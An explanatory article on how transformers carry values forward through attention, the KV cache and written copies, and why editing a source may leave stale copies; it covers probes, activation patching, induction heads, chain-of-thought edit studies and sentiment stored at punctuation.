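# How transformers carry earlier values forward, and why a copy can outlast its source

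## How information moves from earlier words to later ones

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a long list of numbers for each token, and uses the list at the last token to predict the next one. The lists at later tokens take in information from the lists at earlier ones, which is how a model can answer a question about something stated a thousand words before. As a result, a fact stated once can end up in many places inside the model, and correcting the original statement does not necessarily correct the other copies.

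Companies that run language models store these numbers and reuse them, because recomputing them for a long document takes time and money. Several research groups, mostly in 2026, have edited, hidden or deleted some of the stored numbers and measured which version of a fact the model then gives.

Suppose a text begins "The deadline is 12 March", says some sentences later "so the report is due on 12 March", and ends with the question "When is the report due?" The first date is the source, the place where the text first states the value. If the deadline moves to 19 March and an editor changes only the first sentence, the second date is visibly wrong. The network's stored numbers may also be out of date, depending on how the network computes and what the editor did with those numbers.

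### Layers, hidden states and attention

A transformer is a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small or mid-sized model. For each token at each layer it computes one vector, the hidden state (also called the residual stream activation). At the bottom of the stack the hidden state reflects only the token itself. Each layer then adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, layer $\ell$ computes

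$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state after attention has made its addition. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the part that brings in other positions, and it is the only part that does, a point that DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, make the starting point of their experiments. So if the state at the word "report" contains anything about 12 March, attention put it there.

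For each position $i$, an attention head multiplies the hidden state by three matrices, fixed once training ends, to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at $i$ with the keys at $i$ and at every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the value vectors:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

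Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. One more matrix maps the result $o_i$ back into the hidden state. A layer runs many such heads side by side. (The formulas leave out a rescaling of the hidden state and a rotation of queries and keys that encodes their position.)

Later words cannot affect the hidden states of earlier ones because attention is causal, with sums that run only over $j \le i$. The words before "12 March" therefore get the same hidden states whatever the date is. Li (2026) confirmed this by measurement in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, where changing one field in a prompt altered the keys and values before it by exactly zero.

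Words after the date can take in information from the words before them. At layer 10, a head averages value vectors computed from hidden states that nine layers of attention have already mixed. Information about the date can therefore reach the question directly, or it can move into the word "on" at one layer and from "on" into the question at a higher one. The number of layers limits how long such a chain can get. Barez and colleagues describe a small, well-understood case in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer writes each token's identity into the state of the next token, and a head in the second layer uses that information to continue repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the state at C contains the information that B came before it, which is how the second head finds C as the likely continuation.

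### What the cache keeps

A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and saves the keys and values of every position at every layer in the KV cache. For each new token, it then computes only that token's own states and gets all information about earlier tokens from the cache.

Some papers describe information as held in the cache and others as held in hidden states. These descriptions differ mostly in wording, because keys and values are fixed projections of the hidden state at the same layer. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the keys and values from the hidden states in six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In layers with full attention, the rebuilt keys and values matched the cached ones exactly. In layers where each position attends only to a recent window of text, the values still matched,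 but rebuilding the keys also required the position within the window. Each model produced the same text with and without a cache when generating 30 tokens.

Projecting a hidden state into keys and values can lose information. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the models tested, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers, while the keys and the values at one layer have 1,024 each. But later positions can't access whatever the projection leaves out at that layer, so for information a later word can use, being in the cache is equivalent to being in the hidden states.

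Hybrid models, which mix attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text, are an exception. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) include one such model, Qwen3.8-27B, and note that hiding positions in its attention layers does not change its running summaries.

### One attention step in numbers

Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, the first standing for 12 March and the second for 19 March, and that value vectors equal hidden states. (Real models spread this information over thousands of unlabeled numbers.) Take three positions: "deadline" with state (0, 0), the first date with state (10, 0), and the word "on" in "due on", which starts at (0, 0). We leave the second date, which comes after "on", out of the sum for now.

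At the first layer, suppose the scaled scores between the query at "on" and the three keys are 0, 2.08 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 8 and 1, so the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The head's output is 0.8 × (10, 0) = (8, 0). The state at "on" becomes (8, 0), so it now holds information about a date that the word "on" alone doesn't provide.

At the second layer, the question attends to the source with weight 0.2, to "on" with weight 0.7, and to positions without date information with weight 0.1. It receives 0.2 × (10, 0) + 0.7 × (8, 0) = (7.6, 0), so the answer is 12 March.

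Now an editor changes the deadline to 19 March and replaces the source's cached entries, at both layers, with (0, 10). For simplicity the two dates have the same keys, so the weights do not move. Nobody has recomputed "on", and its stored state is still (8, 0). The question receives

$$0.2 \times (0, 10) + 0.7 \times (8, 0) = (5.6,\ 2.0)$$

and the model still answers 12 March, although the first sentence now gives the other date and so do its cached states.

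This outcome depends on the weights. With 0.7 on the source and 0.2 on "on", the question would have received (1.6, 7.0) and the edit would have worked. The architecture allows a copy to outlast its source and decide the answer, but it doesn't require either. One has to measure how often this happens in trained models.

### Written copies and hidden copies

Any later position that holds information from the source is a carrier. It can hold it in two ways.

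The second "12 March" is a written copy, meaning that the visible text repeats the value. Written copies can greatly improve recall. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned one word to a first key and another word to a second key, with 1,024 tokens of filler after each assignment. When asked for the first key's word, the model got 0 of 400 right. It got 399 right when the prompt restated the first assignment near the question.

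In the worked example, the state at "on" is a hidden copy, because it holds the date even though the word "on" doesn't state it. This is a natural place for one in a real model, since at "on" the model is already predicting the next word, and the best prediction is the date. A hidden copy may also hold a conclusion drawn from the value instead of the value itself. If the text also gives today's date as 14 March, for example, some later state may hold "overdue". Swapping one date for another elsewhere in the cache does not change that stored conclusion.

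The papers use "carrier" and "note" in different senses. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) use "carrier" for a passage whose cached states hold an earlier value that its text does not name. In *Contiguity, Not Importance*, Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026) use it for the unchanged piece of text that contains the answer. DeLise and Cromelin use it for the later spot where a marker and a secret code appear together. Li's notes are conclusions stored in cached states, where a reader of the text can't see them, while Zhou and colleagues use "notes" for ordinary sentences in the prompt. From here on, "carrier" has the broad sense, covering both written and hidden values, and Li's notes are called "stored conclusions".

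### Four ways to change the source

"The deadline changed" can mean four different things to the model.

An editor can change or delete text and have the model recompute everything from that point on, as ordinary serving software does. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), which describes a cache manager for AI agents, explains that changing a message in the middle of a conversation invalidates all cached states after it, even where the later messages are unchanged.

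The editor can instead replace only the source's cached states and keep the rest, as in the worked example. The kept states are then stale, because the model computed them from the old text. Li's experiment with an order whose status changes uses this method. It saves computation, since the model would otherwise have to reprocess thousands of tokens after an edit of only a few.

A system can also block access to the source without replacing it. Masking sets the source's attention scores to minus infinity, which makes its weights zero. Zhou and colleagues stress that this leaves the stored keys and values, the positions and all later states unchanged, and that it frees no memory. Dropping frees memory by discarding the source's cache entries. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes a serving system that does this during a task. Segments processed after the drop cannot attend to the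 dropped part, but segments that the model computed earlier with that part in view keep their states. In the worked example, masking the source spreads its weight of 0.2 over the other positions, and the question receives (7.0, 0), which supports only the old date.

Later text can also correct the source, as in "Correction: the deadline is now 19 March." The cache still holds the old sentence and its copies alongside the correction, and the model could attend to the old date when it computed the correction's states.

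| What happens to the source | Written copy ("due on 12 March") | Hidden copy (the state at "on") |
|---|---|---|
| Text edited or deleted, everything after it recomputed | Survives | Goes, but new ones can form after a surviving written copy |
| Only the source's cached states replaced | Survives | Survives, now stale |
| Source masked or dropped | Survives | Survives |
| A later statement supersedes it | Survives | Survives, beside states that hold the new date |

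The middle column has the same entry in every row because no operation on the source removes a written copy. Even after full recomputation, the text still gives two dates. The top right cell follows from this, because when the model recomputes the states after "so the report is due on 12 March", they take in the old date again, this time from the copy.

"Survives" means only that the copy is still there for later positions to read. It does not mean that the model answers from it.

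### Probes, transplants and recovery

A probe tests whether a hidden state contains a piece of information. Researchers run the model on many texts with different deadlines, collect the hidden state at a chosen word, such as "on", and train a small classifier to predict the date from that state alone. The classifier is usually linear, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $W$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples. If it does well on new texts, the date can be read from the hidden state at that word.

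A powerful enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything, so careful researchers add a control when they use one as a probe. Barez and colleagues describe the standard control, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's high accuracy may come more from its own ability to learn patterns than from information in the model.

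Activation patching tests how a model's hidden states affect its output. Researchers run the model on two versions of a text, copy chosen states from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match. Qasim and colleagues ran one prompt asking for the capital of Australia and another asking what language people speak in France, then replaced all of the second run's hidden states at a chosen layer with those from the first. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. This confirms that the hidden states determine the output, but copying all of them cannot show where the answer is stored. Researchers can learn more about its location by copying the states at only a few positions.

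Recovery puts a number on the result. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers the new answer to the old one; Mao and colleagues use the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, averaged over the length of each answer. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{fresh}} - m_{\text{stale}}}$$

where "stale" is the cache before any repair and "fresh" is a new prefill of the edited text. In the worked example, with $m$ as the second number minus the first:

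| States taken from the 19 March version | What the question receives | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | (7.6, 0) | 0 |
| Source only | (5.6, 2.0) | 0.26 |
| "on" only | (2.0, 5.6) | 0.74 |
| Both | (0, 7.6) | 1 |

A recovery of 0.26 leaves the answer unchanged, so Mao and colleagues also count how often the generated answer switches. The two middle rows add up to 1 here only because the example has no nonlinear steps after the change. In a real network, they may not, and individual values can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the stale and fresh caches barely differ, the fraction can become very large. Mao and colleagues exclude cases with no difference and don't cap the remaining values.

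Transplanting a state also differs from recomputing it in place, as Mao and colleagues emphasize. The transplanted "on" comes from a run in which the source was already 19 March. If the editor instead recomputes "on" while the cached source is still the old one, attention reads (10, 0) again and the state comes out as (8, 0), as before, so recovery is 0 instead of the transplant's 0.74. A transplant can therefore identify the position that matters without showing that recomputing it would repair anything. Outside the laboratory, only recomputation is available, because anyone who had a correct cache to copy from would not need a repair.

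### Readable information and used information

If the question's weight on "on" is set to zero in the worked example, a probe on "on" still reads off the date perfectly, even though the date there has no effect on the answer. This is the basic reason a probe cannot show that the model uses the information, and the literature treats it as settled. *What do your logits know?* (2026) repeats the warning before relying on probes. Barez and colleagues add that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads.

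There is good evidence that trained models carry information they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on an ordinary dataset with models trained on a control dataset in which a linguistic property, such as verb tense, could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. Karim and colleagues found the same gap within single answers. They took the trials on which Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong word, with 256 tokens of filler, and trained a linear probe on the final hidden state at the position where the model answers. The probe found the right word 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance. They measure the gap by dividing the information the output carries about the correct value by the information the hidden state carries about it. A ratio near 0 means that the value is present in the hidden state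 but has little effect on the answer.

A model can also use information that probes can barely read, so a weak probe result is poor evidence that a copy is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. Each position in these models is a patch of the image, except for one extra position that collects the answer. In the middle layers, the states at the object positions influenced the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count easily from the same positions, but changing those states no longer affected the output, apparently because attention had stopped moving the count to the answer position.

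Interventions can also mislead, especially when a text holds several copies of a value. Suppose that a researcher masks the source and the model still answers 12 March. The model may never have needed the source, or it may have read the source before and switched to the copy at "on" once the source was masked. Erasing the date from "on" while the source stays visible is ambiguous for the same reason, and Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after such a removal does not show that the information was unused. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the source and its copies separately, so that they disagree, and then check which one the answer follows.

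## A value written out again in the text

Written copies are the easiest carriers to make disagree with their source, because this only requires editing the text. They are also common, because a model that works through a problem in steps repeats the problem's numbers and then its own results. Later tokens can attend to every number it writes.

### How a model copies a token

The best-understood copying mechanism is the two-head circuit that continues A B C A B with C. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked it out in toy transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and named the later head an induction head.

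Suppose a model is predicting the next token after the text "due 12 March so due", where each word is one token. The early head has added a record of the previous token to each token's state, so the state at "12" contains both "12" and a record that "due" came before it.

The induction head builds its query from the current token and its keys from these records of predecessors. In a simplified version, the score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

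$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } x_{j-1} = x_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. With $\beta = 4$, a match contributes $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and every other position contributes 1. At the last "due", this gives:

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | due | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 12 | due | 4 | 0.93 |
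| 3 | March | 12 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | so | March | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | due | so | 0 | 0.02 |

The value vectors carry each position's own token, so the head's output is mostly "12", which raises the probability of "12" as the next token. Once the model has written "12", the head runs again with "12" as the query, finds the match at "March", and the model writes "March". The head copies the date one token at a time, so no single state has to represent the whole date.

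Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such sequences, but the heads still attended to the right tokens.

This circuit does not give a correction extra weight. Suppose a text says "due 12 March" twice and then corrects it to "due 19 March". At the next "due", all three numbers score 4, so the old date gets two thirds of the weight on matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows mathematically that, when attention is sharp enough, the circuit counts how often each token followed the same context. With softer attention, it also gives some weight to partial matches. A large model has many other heads, some of which may respond to recency or to a word like "correction", so the model will not always predict the old date. But each extra written copy of that date gives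 an induction head another place to find it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that these heads matter well beyond toy models. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat" appears again later, induction heads promote "sat on the mat". The paper proposed that the same process underlies much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. Barez and colleagues note that the heads appear abruptly during training, just as that ability sharply improves.

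Experiments that switch the heads off mostly support the narrower claim about copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all induction heads while models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) switched off only the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia models, and accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt fell from 0.66 to 0.26 in one test and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another.

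Copying depends on MLPs as well as attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but removing the MLP in the same layer hurt copying about as much as removing the top head, or more.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Copying one token at a time can't easily explain translation, because the same word may take two tokens in one language and four in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that copy whole words.

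The researchers tested heads on words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained random tokens followed by the word, then repeated the whole sequence. The researchers took one head's output from the position just before the word's second appearance and inserted it into a run whose first half was different. Then they measured whether this made "ax" more likely after "w". A head that passes this test has to carry more than the next token. Many of the heads that passed attend to the end of the coming word, where models tend to collect its meaning, while ordinary induction heads attend to its first token.

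Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each group of heads with their averages. Without the concept heads, accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms fell, while verbatim copying held up. Without the token heads, copying nonsense strings failed. Lists of English words survived either removal, since either group can copy them. (The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear-cut.)

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence when the prompt called for an exact copy. Llama-3-8B turned a four-line Python loop into a single line that did the same thing.

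A written copy can therefore hold a value without repeating the source's words. "12 March" may come back as "12 de marzo" or "the middle of next week", and a search for the original string will find neither. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) ran into this problem when it scanned conversations for traces of deleted records. The scanner found wording from the deleted answer in later turns of 24 of the 96 histories. It generally missed summaries and derived values, though, and it could match short numbers by accident, so the true count could be higher or lower. (These later turns came from independent sources, so even the real matches were not copies of the deleted record.)

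### Why recomputation leaves a written copy in place

Because attention is causal, the hidden state at position $i$ is a function of the tokens up to that position:

$$h_i = F(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_i)$$

Full recomputation applies $F$ to the edited list of tokens, so a hidden copy of the old value disappears unless another token still carries that value. A copy written in the text is one of the $x$'s, so recomputation takes it as input and does not change it.

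In "so the report is due on 12 March", the recomputed state at "on" may well predict "19", because the first sentence now gives that date. The next token is still "12", because recomputation reruns $F$ without choosing the existing tokens again. If the model itself had written this sentence, "12" would at first have been only a prediction, a hidden copy in the state at "on". Once chosen, it would have become part of the text, and the model would have processed it as input just like the words of the prompt.

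*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) gives a contrasting case in models that answer questions about images. When the answer position was blocked from attending to the question, the question's content still reached it through the punctuation and answer-format tokens in between. The text of those tokens would be the same after any question, so replacing the question and recomputing everything would leave no trace of the old one in them.

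Text can also preserve a conclusion drawn from a value after the value itself is gone. If someone corrects the deadline but leaves the sentence "The report is overdue", a model will read that sentence again at every prefill. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the effect in AI agents that save notes as text and consult them later. When the source fact was corrected but the outdated conclusion stayed in memory, the agents answered 90.7 percent of 462 questions correctly. Deleting the conclusion raised this to 99.6 percent. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length gave 99.1 percent, so the extra errors came mainly from the conclusion's content rather than from the added text.

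So the correction usually prevailed, although both statements were in view. The longer the error went unnoticed, the more conclusions the agents built on it, and the less it helped to correct only the source. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every summary or extracted fact carry a record of the events it came from. Deleting only the transcript leaves these more convenient copies in place.

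### Changing a number in written reasoning

Models produce most of their own written copies in chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write before an answer. To test whether a model uses these copies, researchers change one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. Lanham and colleagues showed in 2023 that truncating or corrupting steps can lower accuracy. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) introduced small errors, such as changing "1.5" to "15", and had models continue as if the text were their own.

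This design leaves no stale states after the edit, because the model recomputes them all. The old value can still come from the problem statement, from earlier steps, or from hidden states before the edit. At least one such hidden state almost always exists. If the model wrote the original number itself, the state just before that number must have predicted it, and an edit can't change earlier states. Later positions can attend to that state, at least in the upper layers.

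Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran the cleanest version of the test. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply four-digit numbers by the school method, writing out every digit and carry. In one example, 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, and they changed the written carry from 2 to 4. The next step, 9 × 7 plus the carry, then came to 67 instead of 65, and the model answered 59471 instead of the correct 59451.

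An edit counted as followed when the result matched a simulation of the whole procedure with the altered number. That happened in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74 percent. The rate was higher in a second task, finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. These conditions favour following the text, because the same small model largely failed at such multiplications when it had to answer without written steps.

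The rates drop sharply when a model has another way to reach the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning and counted how often it then reached a wrong answer. When they changed numbers or operators, Gemma-2-9B went wrong in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 64.5 percent on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B went wrong in about 12 percent of cases on GSM8K and about 78 percent on the harder set.

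Adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as more than doubling it. The timing of the edit mattered more than the size of the error. Across all tasks, edits a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers in 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 22.5 percent for edits three quarters of the way through. This is partly because an early edit leaves more steps in which the error can spread.

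Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning constrains the answer when the task is hard for the model. The arithmetic comparison is good evidence because the type of edit stays the same and the answers are whole numbers, which are easy to score. A third model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, fits the conclusion less well. It solved only 38.5 percent of the word problems to begin with, yet altered steps led it to a wrong answer in just 5.1 percent of cases. Training on long reasoning apparently makes a model less dependent on any one step.

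von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found the same robustness in nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They inserted wrong steps and invented facts, among other disturbances, at five points in each chain and sampled eight continuations. For most models and disturbances, nearly every problem still had at least five correct continuations out of eight. All nine models had solved every one of these problems beforehand, so by Jia and Mu's account this is where one would expect recovery.

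Much of this recovery took place in the open. The models wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" and worked the step out again, and irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than three times as long. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning, which removed many of these phrases but kept the content, accuracy fell. In such cases a new written value replaces the altered one, and the answer follows the new text. (Li found that written reasoning can also make an edit to the cache take effect.)

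### A wrong last line after correct steps

All of these experiments let the model continue writing. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to GSM8K problems and asked only for the answer. Most of these solutions end with a line like "The answer is 24", which restates the result of the steps. Garcia varied the steps and the last line separately, so the two written results could differ. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

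| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B**, correct steps | 100 | 40 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B**, wrong steps | 95 | 2 |
| **Qwen3-8B**, correct steps | 100 | 35 |
| **Qwen3-8B**, wrong steps | 99 | 5 |

Errors in the steps barely affect the answer when the last line is right. When the last line is wrong, correct steps help, but most answers are still wrong.

In a larger test with correct steps and a wrong last line, Qwen2.5-3B repeated the wrong number in 63 percent of cases, Mistral-7B in 98 percent and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30 percent and Qwen2.5-32B in 1 percent. Size probably explains much of the difference, but the three smaller models were also given a more forceful version of the wrong line than the two larger ones, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

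This result affects how to interpret older experiments on corrupted reasoning. Corrupting the final third of a solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When the answer line was removed beforehand, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Most of the 76-point drop therefore comes from one written copy of the answer, so it does not show that the last steps contain the crucial computation.

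Correcting a copy may also have less effect than introducing an error into it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited structured intermediate results that models had written before a verdict. Adding an error changed right answers more reliably than removing an error fixed wrong ones.

### Where the right answer comes from when the written number has no effect

A model that still answers correctly after a number in its text is altered must get the correct value, or a way to compute it, from somewhere else. The rest of the visible text is often enough, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the model used a hidden copy.

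Some of the failures in the multiplication experiment show this. Zhu and colleagues classed 1,291 of their 2,616 unsuccessful edits as shortcuts, mostly in steps where one factor is 0 or 1. In one case, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The next digit it wrote changed accordingly, but the model then gave the same product as before. Multiplying by 1 only requires copying the other number, and 7967 was still in the problem. Most of the remaining failures were addition mistakes or partial products that contradicted the digits written above them.

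Other steps can supply the value too. When Garcia removed the answer line and corrupted the final third of the steps, Qwen2.5-3B still got 92 percent right. It could solve only 6 percent of the problems without a written solution, so the difference must have come from the intact steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar result from altering single steps in longer chains. Even when the altered step was important, the model could recover the answer from the others.

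Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for a hidden route in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a reasoning model's thinking. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through and concluded that the result was $20, but then gave the correct final answer of $18.

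On GSM8K problems, three R1 models behaved this way in 55 to 78 percent of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected itself in writing more often, but still combined a wrong conclusion with a right answer in 20.1 percent of cases.

Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models detect the error internally. The main alternative they consider is that the model solves the problem again when it writes the answer. They tested this by masking the question, and the pattern persisted. But reasoning normally restates the numbers in a problem, so written copies remain after the question is masked, and a model could solve the problem again from those.

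Unedited runs also give some reason for caution. When an R1 model made its own error on GSM8K, its final answer was right in only about 7 to 11 percent of cases, based on the proportions Phan and colleagues report. A model with a general ability to detect errors should have caught more of them. The low rate is what we would expect if the model is solving the problem again, because inserted errors mostly fall on problems it can solve, while its own errors fall on problems it can't.

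The evidence that hidden states contain information about errors is stronger than the evidence that models use it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. Given one chain of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 95 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the time after only the first step. A classifier that used only the text was right 59 percent of the time. Yet four attempts to use this signal to fix the errors failed, including steering and transplanting the hidden states. Models also seem unable to report much about edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), their accuracy at judging whether someone had altered it was typically close to chance.

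Transplanting a hidden state into another run tests more directly whether the state holds a usable answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) saved the state at a single token of a written chain of thought and inserted it, at one layer, into a run where the model had to answer directly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) summarises the result: such a state can produce the right answer even when its original chain ended in a wrong one. In those cases, the state held information that the model could use but had not used in the original run.

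*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for a hidden value before the model starts to write. Its problems require an intermediate value, b. From layer 12 upward, the experiment replaced the hidden states at the end of b's equation, or at the last token of the prompt, with states from another problem. In 40 pairs of problems, the value of b that the model then wrote never changed. The model copied out the equation for b in its chain of thought and computed the value from that copy. This was a small preliminary check at two positions, so a hidden value could have been somewhere else, but the written equation was enough to produce the number.

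## Sentiment gathered at commas, and when the source stops being read

Hidden copies are easier to test when they hold something simpler than a computed number, such as sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that small language models collect sentiment at commas, periods and some nouns, and that changing a model's states at those tokens alone shifts its prediction.

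### Two people and a party

The main test used short stories about two people. In one, John loves parties and Mark hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text breaks off after "John feels very". The model should score "excited" higher than "nervous", and the reverse if the last sentence is about Mark. Tigges and colleagues measured the difference between the two words' raw scores (logits) in Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task.

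In this model, a set of attention heads read John's preference mainly from the comma after "John loves parties" and less from the words themselves. They wrote it to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it. The comma looks the same whether John loves parties or hates them, so a preference stored there is a hidden copy.

To find out how much the commas matter, Tigges and colleagues ran each story and a flipped version, in which John hates parties, and moved value vectors from one run into the other. In one condition they replaced the values at the words before the commas and kept the commas' original values. In another they replaced only the values at the commas. In both conditions, the words (the source) and the commas (the copy) carried opposite sentiments.

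| Values taken from the flipped story | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Phrases only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas therefore accounted for about as much of the effect as the phrases did. A change of −100 percent would make the two words equally likely, so none of these changes reversed the answer on average.

All three conditions kept the attention weights from the original run. Otherwise, the model could attend less to an altered comma and take the preference from the words instead, and the test would understate the comma's normal contribution. The result therefore describes only how much of the preference travels through the commas in an undisturbed run. A model working from a stale cache can shift its attention, so it could depend on the commas more or less than this.

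Tigges and colleagues found a similar result in ordinary movie reviews. They took reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, then removed the component of the hidden states that distinguishes positive from negative text. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent, a drop nearly half as large, although many of the commas presumably did not follow an emotional phrase. Removing random components had almost no effect.

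### The period matters more at a distance

A second version of the party stories put irrelevant text, about hats and bicycle rides, between each preference and the final question. Here the preference ended in a period ("John loves parties."), and Tigges and colleagues compared the periods with the words before them:

$$r = \frac{\text{change in logit difference from patching the periods}}{\text{change in logit difference from patching the phrases before them}}$$

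At $r = 1$ the two matter equally. The last column below gives the periods' share of the combined effect, $r/(1+r)$, assuming the two effects add up, as they did for the commas.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Ratio $r$ | Periods' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

With 22 added tokens, the periods had 15 percent more effect than the phrases that state the preference. This ratio would also rise if the periods' effect stayed constant while the phrases' effect shrank, for example because the added words also carried the preference. The 0.29 is not directly comparable with the near-equal split for commas, since both the punctuation and the sentences differ.

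Tigges and colleagues call the distance result only a first step, and suggest that this kind of collection may become more important as models handle longer texts. Twenty-two tokens is a short distance, and their experiments used only small, old models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Later evidence is mixed on whether the pattern holds in larger models.

### Periods and line breaks in later models

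Larger models do have the information available at punctuation. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct a sentence from the hidden state at the period that ended it. They did this for seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" were reconstructed perfectly from every layer they tested. Lists of three to five nouns were typically reconstructed word for word more than 85 percent of the time, and complex sentences more than half the time.

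The layers tested include the first, so one round of attention is apparently enough to bring the words of a short sentence into the period. This makes the result weaker evidence of a purposeful summary, since the period may hold those words just because it attended to them. Like a probe, the decoder shows only that the information is present, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models use the state at a period, though only in small models fine-tuned to answer questions about simple facts and rules. They replaced the state at the first period with the state from another prompt, then asked about the other prompt's first sentence. In GPT-2, the answer matched the transplanted state most often at layer 4. By that layer, transplanting the sentence itself had lost most of its effect.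 In a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of matching answers jumped from about 20 to about 60 percent at layer 4 and then fell back. In Gemma 2B, transplanting the period had almost no effect at any layer.

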